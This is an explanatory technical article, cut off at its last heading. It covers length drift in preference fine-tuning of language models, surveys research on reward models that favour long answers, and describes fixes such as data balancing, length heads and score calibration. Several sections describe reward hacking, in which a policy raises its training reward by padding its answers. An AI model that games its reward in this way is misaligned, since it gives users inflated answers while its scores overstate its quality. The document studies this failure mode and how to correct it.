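# Length drift in preference-based fine-tuning of language models and how it is controlled

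## How preference-based fine-tuning works and what length drift is

Length drift is a sustained change in a language model's average answer length during fine-tuning that the task does not require. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose mean answer length on a Russian chat benchmark grew from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens after fine-tuning on preferences between answers. A version trained another way scored slightly higher with a mean answer length of 1,220 tokens.

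Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a model that can already produce fluent text, using judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers use it because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. The judgments record which answer won but not why, and the winners tend to be a little longer than the losers.

### Where an answer's length comes from

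A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $n$ tokens is the product of the steps, as Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) write in *A Long Way to Go*:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

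Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before step $t$. The distribution $\pi$ is the policy, a word that comes from reinforcement learning.

The model's vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, and generation stops when the software draws it. No separate setting controls length. At each step the model assigns this token some probability, usually tiny in mid-sentence and much larger after a natural close. If the probability were the same at every step, which is unrealistic, answers would average 100 tokens at 1% and 200 tokens at 0.5%. A change too small to notice at any single step can therefore double the length of the answers.

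Training can therefore change length without anyone intending it. An update that makes a long answer more likely as a whole also tends to make the end token less likely at the points where that answer continued. Length also affects an answer's total log-probability, because the logarithm of the product above is a sum with one term per token. None of these terms is positive, so long answers usually have a lower total than short ones. Several training methods compare these totals.

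### From example answers to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard sequence. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate good example answers. The SFT model then produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person (or, often, another model) marks the better one. The result is a preference pair, with a chosen ("winning") answer $y_w$ and a rejected ("losing") answer $y_l$.

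To turn these choices into scores, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $y_1$ leads by 1, and 88% when it leads by 2. Real preferences do not always fit this formula. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that judges differ from one another and that preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. For length, the bigger problem is probably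 that the formula ignores why an answer won. It treats an answer that won because it was thorough the same as one that won because it looked thorough.

The next step is to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a numerical score. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. With $\phi$ for its parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all preference pairs, the loss is

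$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss falls as the reward model scores chosen answers further above rejected ones. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early paper on summarizing Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave the policy one reward for the entire summary and none at the steps in between. That single reward cannot show when a summary had covered enough.

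Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to score well, under a restraint:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The policy in training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{KL}$ measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has been the usual algorithm for maximizing the objective. Stiennon and colleagues included the KL penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

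A reward model only approximates quality, so with enough training the score can keep rising while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimization. One remedy is early stopping, which here means ending the training run early, not cutting off an individual answer.

The penalized objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

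$Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the exponent divides the reward by $\beta$, small differences in reward can have large effects. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 2.7, and an advantage of 0.3 multiplies them by about 20. A reward model that gives longer answers a small, consistent bonus can therefore increase the average length substantially. The KL term penalizes any departure from the reference model, not length specifically.

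### Training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above so that the reward stands alone on one side:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term with $Z(x)$ cancels. With the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, what remains is the implicit reward of an answer:

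$$u_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

The DPO loss compares the implicit rewards of the chosen and the rejected answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y_w) - u_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by $\beta$ times a log-ratio. The implicit reward is positive when training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative when less likely. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, both implicit rewards are zero at the first step and every pair has the same loss, $\log 2$ or about 0.69. Each update then pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with the most weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly.

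DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and takes little compute because the policy does not have to generate anything during training. As a result, no training step measures how long the policy's own answers have become. Raheja and Pochhi add that the KL restraint in DPO holds only at the exact solution, not during the training that leads to it. The log-ratio, like the log-probability, is a sum over tokens, so a 300-token answer contributes three times as many terms as a 100-token one.

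### Scoring answers against their group

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as a variant of PPO that uses less memory. For each prompt the policy generates a group of $G$ answers. Each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

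An answer's advantage is how far its score is above or below the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The reward can come from a reward model or from an automatic check. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for a check that awards 1 when an answer is equivalent to the reference solution and 0 otherwise. If two answers in a group of eight pass, each of them gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the comparison teaches the policy nothing. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does, to avoid dividing by zero.)

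*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that every token in an answer receives the same advantage. A redundant paragraph in a winning answer therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

### When longer answers count as drift

Growth in length is not drift if the extra tokens carry information the user wanted. A medical answer that adds a missing warning about drug interactions has become longer for a good reason. Stiennon and colleagues treated the right length of a summary as part of the task, since it depends on the tradeoff between conciseness and coverage. Singhal and colleagues also accept that optimizing for length can be legitimate when it brings more information.

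Length exploitation is a narrower term for cases where the policy raises its training score by changing the length of its answers instead of improving them. Showing exploitation takes more evidence than showing drift, because it requires establishing why the length changed as well as that it did.

That evidence is often hard to get. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case where the reward came from rubrics, checklists of things an answer should or should not contain, and mean length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training. Longer answers satisfied more of the items that required something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with the items that required something to be absent. Much of this growth would look like improvement on the checklist, but longer answers also make more claims, and each extra claim may be false. The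 evidence is correlational, so it does not establish that the rubric design caused the growth.

Length can also drift downwards. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested how well inexpensive models serve as graders in GRPO training. In one run with a particularly inaccurate grader, mean length fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49.

### Measuring length

The most common measure is the mean number of tokens per answer on a fixed set of prompts. The median should be reported with it, because a few very long answers can raise the mean. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) gives both figures for a widely used set of human preferences over dialogue from the AI company Anthropic. The chosen answers have a mean of 79.6 tokens and a median of 57, while the rejected answers have a mean of 75.7 and a median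 of 51.

Expressing answer length as a ratio to the starting model's makes runs easier to compare, provided it is clear which model that is. Tsymboi and colleagues saw answers grow to about 1.5 times the length of the SFT model's, which was about 1.85 times the length of the original model's before SFT.

Developers normally set a token limit on answers during training, and an answer is truncated if it reaches that limit before the model has ended it. The share of truncated answers shows when mean length has stopped being informative. In the finance and legal runs of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, mean length rose from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900 under a limit of 5,000, and by the end between 35% and 96% of answers hit the limit, depending on the run. By then the mean was mostly a product of the limit and could not show how long the answers would have been without it. The paper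 leaves open whether the growth was useful elaboration or padding.

### Judges and length

Measuring whether the longer answers are better is harder, because judges often favour length. A longer answer is more likely to include what a judge is looking for, and it can look careful even where it repeats itself. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) warned that people who value informativeness over concision may systematically prefer longer summaries. Its labellers had to judge how well each summary used its own token budget, and length then had no significant effect on quality ratings. Human judgments therefore need not favour length, at least when the instructions explicitly address it.

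Models that act as judges also tend to favour longer responses. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which the judge was a version of GPT-4 known to have this bias. Several iterative training methods reached 2,400 to 3,300 tokens per answer by the third round, while their length-controlled win rates stalled.

A plain win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer to an opponent's. A length-controlled win rate estimates that share if both answers were equally long, typically using a regression that includes the difference in length. Stiennon and colleagues used an early version in 2020. Their models' summaries had grown longer after training on human feedback, and controlling for length lowered the rate at which people preferred them to human-written references by about 5 percentage points. After this adjustment, the larger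 model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its advantage over supervised learning.

Researchers noticed longer outputs from the start. Singhal and colleagues (2023) list both that summarization work and *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which describes a web question-answering system, among the studies that had reported them. They say the field had largely dismissed the growth as an artifact of PPO. From their own experiments, they concluded that the reward models were mostly responsible. Raheja and Pochhi's 2026 survey lists "length hacking" among the standard failure modes of preference learning and attributes it to a biased reward model combined with too little regularization.

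## Learned rewards that favour long answers

Human judges preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of the pairs in WebGPT's dataset of comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on those pairs and found a correlation of 0.72 between its scores and answer length. When they ran PPO against that reward model, the policy's mean answer length rose from 100 tokens to 230.

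### From a slight preference to a strong signal

Any feature that predicts the preferred answer better than chance helps lower a reward model's loss slightly. If length were the only such feature and the longer answer won 55.7% of the time, the Bradley-Terry loss would be lowest when the longer answer's reward was about 0.23 higher, the natural logarithm of 0.557/0.443.

A lead that small can still produce a high correlation, because correlation measures how closely the scores follow length, not how much each extra token raises the score. If a reward model has learned little else, a weak preference for length will account for most of the variation in its scores. This seems to have been true of the WebGPT reward model, which agreed with the human choice on 61.5% of held-out pairs, about six percentage points better than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

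Singhal and colleagues also examined which pairs reward models learn about length from. They trained the models for five epochs (passes through the data) and, for each pair, averaged the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's over every epoch but the first. For most pairs the average stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. The chosen answer was usually the longer one in pairs with a strongly positive average. It was usually shorter when the average was strongly negative, and the model had confidently preferred the rejected answer because it was longer. They argue that a small set of easy pairs has an outsized effect on training, and that the model mostly learns about length from these pairs.

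Length is also easy for a network to represent. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the final-layer activations of five reward models to separate padded answers from concise ones. The classifiers' AUC, the chance of ranking a random padded answer above a random concise one, ranged from 0.84 to 1.00.

During reinforcement learning, the policy produces answers of varying length, and the longer ones tend to receive higher rewards than expected. Each update makes those answers more likely, so the next batch is slightly longer on average, and the process repeats.

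The KL penalty slows the growth in length but doesn't cancel it. Singhal and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.04. If two answers are equally likely under the starting model and one gets 0.23 more reward for its length, the exact solution of the penalized objective at that weight would favour the longer one by about 300 to 1. PPO stops far short of the exact solution (these runs lasted 150 to 200 steps), but it moves in that direction.

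### How much of the gain was length

The 2023 experiments covered three datasets and used 7-billion-parameter Llama models throughout.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Open-ended questions | Technical questions | Multi-turn dialogue |
| Source of the preferences | Human labels | Upvotes on StackExchange | A model prompted to write better and worse answers |
| Preference pairs | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
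| Longer answer preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The correlations compare eight answers to the same prompt, so they do not arise merely because some questions need longer answers than others.

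To get the last row, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the mean reward before and after PPO within each bin. If PPO had made answers better at a given length, rewards would have risen within the bins. On WebGPT the total reward rose by 0.82, but the average rise within bins was only 0.02. Nearly all the gain came from making answers longer, because longer answers already received higher rewards.

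The 2% figure is uncertain because answer lengths before and after PPO barely overlapped on WebGPT and Stack, leaving few bins for a fair comparison. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on runs with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the WebGPT answers much closer to their original length. The share not due to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Stack's share may be higher because its answers were already close to the token limit before PPO, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more.

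### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward peaks when the answer reaches a target length $L$, set to 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, compared the policies on 500 held-out prompts per dataset. The length-only policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 64% on RLCD and 59% on Stack, against 58%, 63% and 58% for ordinary PPO. With 500 prompts, the sampling error on each figure is about 2 points, so the two policies are effectively tied on all three datasets.

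The experiment does not show that ordinary PPO taught the policy only to write more, because two policies can reach the same win rate in different ways. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, about half of ordinary PPO's 230.

Length alone also does not fully explain the length-only policy's success. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the WebGPT answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. When they removed the KL penalty from the length-only run, answers grew to 167 tokens and won 53%. They hypothesize that the penalty discourages repetitive text, which has low probability under the starting model, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by describing more. If so, a reward for length can improve content as a side effect.

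The experiment shows that a higher win rate is weak evidence that a reward model is good. A formula that doesn't use the content of the answers did just as well, at least on these datasets and with these judges, who may themselves favour length.

### Changing PPO and leaving the reward model alone

To test whether PPO itself was responsible for the growth, Singhal and colleagues made four changes to the training and kept the reward model as it was:

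- **Higher KL penalty.** They tripled the weight from 0.04 to 0.12. Larger values hindered convergence.
- **Omitting long outputs.** They swapped any answer more than 24 tokens above the starting model's mean length for another answer drawn at random from the batch.
- **Length penalty.** They added $(1 - \mathrm{len}(y)/N)\,\sigma$ to the reward, with $N$ set to the starting model's mean length and $\sigma$ to a moving average of the rewards' standard deviation. An answer twice as long as $N$ loses one standard deviation.
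- **Reward scaling.** They subtracted a moving average from each reward and divided the result by the moving standard deviation.

The table gives the mean length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Higher KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
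| Omitting long outputs | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |

Reward scaling on WebGPT removed most of the growth in length and barely lowered the win rate. Still, every run that converged ended with longer answers than the starting model's and a lower reward than standard PPO's. On RLCD, the higher KL penalty even made answers slightly longer. Four of the twelve runs failed because the reward never rose, as one would expect if PPO had few ways to raise the reward other than by lengthening answers.

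Length also accounted for a similar share of the reward gain under all four changes, so Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause in the reward model. Perhaps the best support for that view is an experiment in their appendix, in which they trained a reward model to judge harmlessness, where a brief refusal is often the safest answer. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and training against it with PPO did not make answers longer. PPO alone therefore does not account for the growth.

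### Repairing the data

The most direct way to fix a reward model that favours long answers is to change its training data. Length balancing groups preference pairs by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers, in steps of 10 tokens. Suppose the chosen answer is about 20 tokens longer than the rejected one in 300 pairs, and about 20 tokens shorter in 200. Balancing discards 100 of the 300, so that length no longer predicts which answer is chosen.

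On WebGPT, length balancing lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On Stack, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09 and accuracy from 70% to 61.9%. On RLCD, accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1%, while the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Some loss of accuracy is expected because balancing discards data. If the test pairs still favour longer answers, a reward model that doesn't use length will also misjudge some pairs that it could have got right by choosing the longer answer.

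On Stack, PPO with the balanced reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and they beat standard PPO's answers 57% of the time. So PPO can improve answers while shortening them, provided the reward model has learned something other than length. On RLCD, however, answers from PPO with the balanced reward model averaged 82 tokens and beat standard PPO's only 44% of the time.

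Singhal and colleagues preserved accuracy better by adding artificial pairs. For each pair, they marked a prompt's rejected answer as chosen and paired it with an answer to a different prompt. These pairs teach the reward model that an answer should at least address the question. Adding 25% more data this way reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 with no loss of accuracy on any dataset. The policies' answers still grew, and on RLCD they reached 112 tokens, longer than under standard PPO. A third attempt, which kept only the pairs where the reward model had low confidence, lowered accuracy on all three datasets.

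### Separating length from quality

Other repairs keep all the data and try to divert the length preference into a part of the model that developers can discard. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a main "expert" to capture what people want and a second to absorb the length bias. They perturbed the second expert so that it would pick up less of an answer's meaning.

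Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, did something similar within a single network. Their input is an ordinary set of preference pairs. The reward model has two output layers, or heads, one for quality ($r^Q$) and one for length ($r^L$), and the usual preference loss applies to their sum. A second loss term controls how each head relates to length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{len} = \big|\rho(r^Q, \mathrm{len})\big| - \rho(r^L, \mathrm{len})$$

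Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Minimizing this term pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards 0 and the length head's towards 1. A third term keeps the two heads' weights orthogonal, so they draw on different directions in the network's internal representation. After training, developers discard the length head and use $r^Q$ alone as the reward.

On OpenAssistant, a set of human-ranked conversations, the quality head's correlation with length was −0.03. Overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% when people had preferred the longer answer, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% when they had preferred the shorter one. The reward model was therefore still wrong more often than right when people had preferred the shorter answer. Removing the overall correlation with length evidently does not remove every preference for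 content that comes with length.

Chen and colleagues compared the policies at matched lengths because their GPT-4 judge might favour long answers. At 210 tokens and above, policies trained with the quality head had the better trade-off between win score and length, under both PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax. Eight college students also preferred them to policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty, again at similar lengths. The panel was small, but matching the lengths makes its preference easier to interpret.

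### Correcting the scores afterwards

Retraining is not always necessary. The method of Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, needs only a batch of answers that a reward model has already scored. It treats each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends on length alone:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\mathrm{len}(y))$$

The method estimates the length bias by fitting a smooth curve of score against length with local regression, which gives nearby lengths more weight than distant ones. It then subtracts the curve's value from each score. Suppose answers of about 1,000 characters average a score of 2.0 and answers of about 2,000 characters average 2.6. If a long answer outscores a short one by only 0.4 points, rather than the 0.6 expected from their lengths, it trails by 0.2 after calibration.

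Huang and colleagues applied this calibration to 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs. Accuracy rose by 3.11 points on average, and changes for individual models ranged from a loss of 1.02 to a gain of 9.22. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. A fixed penalty per character reduced it only to 0.209, partly because the same penalty is too weak for some reward models and too strong for others. Calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

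They also relabelled preference pairs with the calibrated scores and used those pairs for DPO. In one of four setups, a Llama model's answers averaged 1,967 characters before DPO, 2,404 after DPO with the original scores, and 1,867 after DPO with the calibrated scores. Its length-controlled win rate was 41.8% with the original scores and 51.4% with the calibrated ones.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the expected difference in true reward between two answers is zero whatever their lengths. If longer answers are better on average, the curve includes some of that quality, and calibration subtracts it along with the bias. Huang and colleagues recognise the problem and offer a constant that controls how much of the curve to remove.

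Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, also fit a curve, but they use it to retrain the reward model. They start with an ordinary reward model that has length bias. They then train a small network, given only an answer's length, to produce values that follow the reward model's scores as closely as possible. The reward model is then trained on the usual preference loss plus a penalty for any correlation between its scores and the small network's output. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps so that the fitted curve keeps up as the bias changes.

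Reward rose steeply with length among short answers, flattened among longer ones, and in some cases dipped slightly among the longest. A fixed penalty per token cannot match that curve, because a penalty strong enough for short answers penalises long ones too much. Zhao and colleagues report that their corrected reward model improved length-controlled win rates and reduced verbosity, both in DPO and in best-of-N selection, where the reward model picks the best of several answers. The corrected model lost a little overall accuracy, but its accuracy became more even between pairs where the longer answer had won and pairs where the shorter one had.

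### When length is a real sign of quality

All these repairs are designed as if the link between length and reward were mostly error. But where the extra length adds information the user wanted, reward should rise with length, so the repairs should not aim for a correlation of zero.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, make this argument and add that the right weight for length depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for an explanation suited to a five-year-old probably wants some detail. Someone who asks what makes garlic spicy probably wants a sentence or two. Their reward model takes the two-head design from *ODIN* and adds a third head, which reads only the prompt and outputs a weight $w(x)$ for length:

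$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r^L(x,y)$$

They tested it on WebGPT with a different base model from the one in the 2023 experiments.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when the longer answer won | Errors when the shorter answer won | Mean tokens after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 |
| Two heads, length discarded | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 |
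| Length weighted by prompt | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

The starting model averaged 198 tokens. Balancing and the two-head design both made more errors when the longer answer had won and fewer when the shorter one had, and both lowered overall accuracy. The two-head design lost over four points here, compared with less than one in the original OpenAssistant test, so the loss seems to depend heavily on the data. Weighting length by prompt fell in between on both kinds of error and had the best accuracy. With GPT-4o as judge, the policy trained this way beat the ordinary one in 37% of comparisons and lost in 28%. Its answers were shorter, so a judge's bias towards length would have worked against it.

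The evidence is limited partly because Bu and colleagues label pairs by which answer people chose, not by what kind of answer the prompt called for. They call a pair "length-sensitive" if the longer answer won and "length-neutral" if the shorter one did. The gain in accuracy over an ordinary reward model also disappeared on two other base models and on Stack, although the method still did better than balancing or the two-head design there.

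The accuracy figures for all these repairs measure agreement with human choices, but people may choose long answers for poor reasons. When a repaired reward model loses accuracy, it may have stopped recognising useful detail, or it may have stopped copying a human bias. Agreement with the same kind of labels cannot distinguish between the two. A better test needs answers whose quality is known independently of anyone's preference.

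### Length bias in current reward models

Fein and colleagues ran such a test in 2026 with grade-school maths problems, where a solution is either right or wrong. For each problem they generated a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words), and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). They checked how often a reward model scored each correct version above the incorrect solution. Padding should make no difference, since the answer is still right.

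They tested an older reward model built on DeBERTa and four newer ones at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Padded correct solution wins | Padded solution wins after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
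| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa shows the bias that researchers described in 2023. It could not distinguish right from wrong solutions of the same length, but when the right one was much longer, it ranked that one higher 84% of the time. The four newer models err in the opposite direction. Padding a correct solution made all of them more likely to rank a wrong one higher, and AllenAI's model lost 25 points. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating training data against verbosity, which appears to have overcorrected.

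The last column shows a correction made inside the reward model. Fein and colleagues ran the model on padded and concise solutions to the same problems, averaged its final-layer activations for each group, and took the difference as a "length direction". They then removed that component from the activations before the model computed its score. This narrowed the gap in all five models, regardless of the direction of the bias. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects a reward model after training, and covers paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length. Wider coverage may matter, because Lamparth, Fein and colleagues found in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that removing length bias alone can shift optimization towards another bias, such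 as overconfidence.

A reward model's apparent length bias depends on how researchers measure it, so the evidence does not show a simple shift from favouring long answers to favouring short ones. AllenAI's model heavily penalised padding in the maths test, but its scores rose with length across all the answers in RewardBench 2 (rank correlation 0.37). Among answers to the same everyday prompt, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.06). The RewardBench 2 figure is not a clean measure of bias, because it pools different prompts and includes any real advantage that longer answers had.

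The correlation between reward and length within a prompt is the most relevant one for training a policy, since the policy has to choose among possible answers to a given prompt. Across the five models, the average size of that correlation was 0.10 on everyday prompts, whereas Singhal and colleagues found 0.55 to 0.72 in 2023. Some of the drop probably comes from the choice of prompts and of the model that wrote the answers, because even DeBERTa reached only 0.17 in the newer test.

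Fein and colleagues used the local-regression method to calibrate their five models' scores afterwards. This reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together, but within individual prompts the correlation rose from 0.10 to about 0.12. A likely reason is that the fitted curve combines the reward model's preference for length with the tendency of some prompts to attract both longer answers and higher scores. Subtracting that curve within a single prompt can then correct too much. On maths problems, where each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions, 62.1% of picks were correct without either correction, 61.2% with calibration and 62.8% with the length direction removed.

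## How direct preference optimization lengthens answers, and length terms in its loss

In the Anthropic dialogue data, chosen answers are on average only about four tokens longer than rejected ones. In 2024 Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on those pairs with DPO, and its answers were about twice as long on average. The same thing happened with summaries of Reddit posts, where chosen summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2.

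DPO has no separate reward model that could score longer answers higher, so the added length must come from the preference pairs, from how the loss sums over their tokens, or from what happens to answers that the pairs don't cover. All three seem to contribute.

### One term per token

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, trace part of the problem to the sum inside the implicit reward. Token by token, that reward is

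$$u_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and the log-ratio is 0.02 on every token of both. The policy then gives each token about 2% more probability than the reference model does, and nothing distinguishes the two answers per token. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit rewards are

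$$u_w = 0.1 \times 300 \times 0.02 = 0.6, \qquad u_l = 0.1 \times 200 \times 0.02 = 0.4$$

The margin is 0.2, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598. The lower loss counts as an improvement on this pair, although the policy has learned nothing about why one answer is better. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) gives this as its reason for replacing the sum over tokens with a mean, which would make the margin here zero.

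Length also enters the gradient, the direction in which each update moves the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\beta\,\sigma(u_l - u_w)\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t})\Big]$$

The formula is for a single pair and omits the prompt and earlier tokens for brevity. The factor $\sigma(u_l - u_w)$ is the pair's gradient weight, and every token in both answers shares it. In the example, 300 terms push probabilities up and 200 push them down. Raheja and Pochhi conclude that the gradient encourages verbosity if chosen answers are systematically longer.

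Lu and colleagues argue that a longer chosen answer gets an overestimated reward, so such pairs contribute more to the gradient. The formula supports only part of this. A longer chosen answer adds more terms to the gradient, but a larger margin lowers the gradient weight, from 0.5 to 0.45 in the example.

At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero, so the margin is zero whatever the lengths. Once the policy has moved, the effect of length depends on which answer is longer. If the 300-token answer in the example were the rejected one, the same log-ratio of 0.02 would give a margin of −0.2 and raise the loss to 0.798. For a small uniform shift, gains on some pairs offset losses on others, so the net effect depends roughly on the average difference in length. In the Anthropic data that difference is 3.9 tokens, which would produce an average margin of only 0.008, far too little to explain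 a doubling.

The log-ratio also cannot be positive for every answer, because probabilities must add up to 1. Its average over answers drawn from the reference model is the negative of a KL divergence, so that average is never above zero. Developers usually run SFT on the chosen answers first, so those answers resemble the reference model's own. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, therefore expect the implicit reward of chosen answers to be negative on average and to fall during training. At −0.02 per token, the longer chosen answer in the example would score 0.2 lower than the shorter one. So length affects the sum, but whether extra tokens raise or lower it depends on the sign of their log-ratios.

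### Whether the sum penalizes long answers

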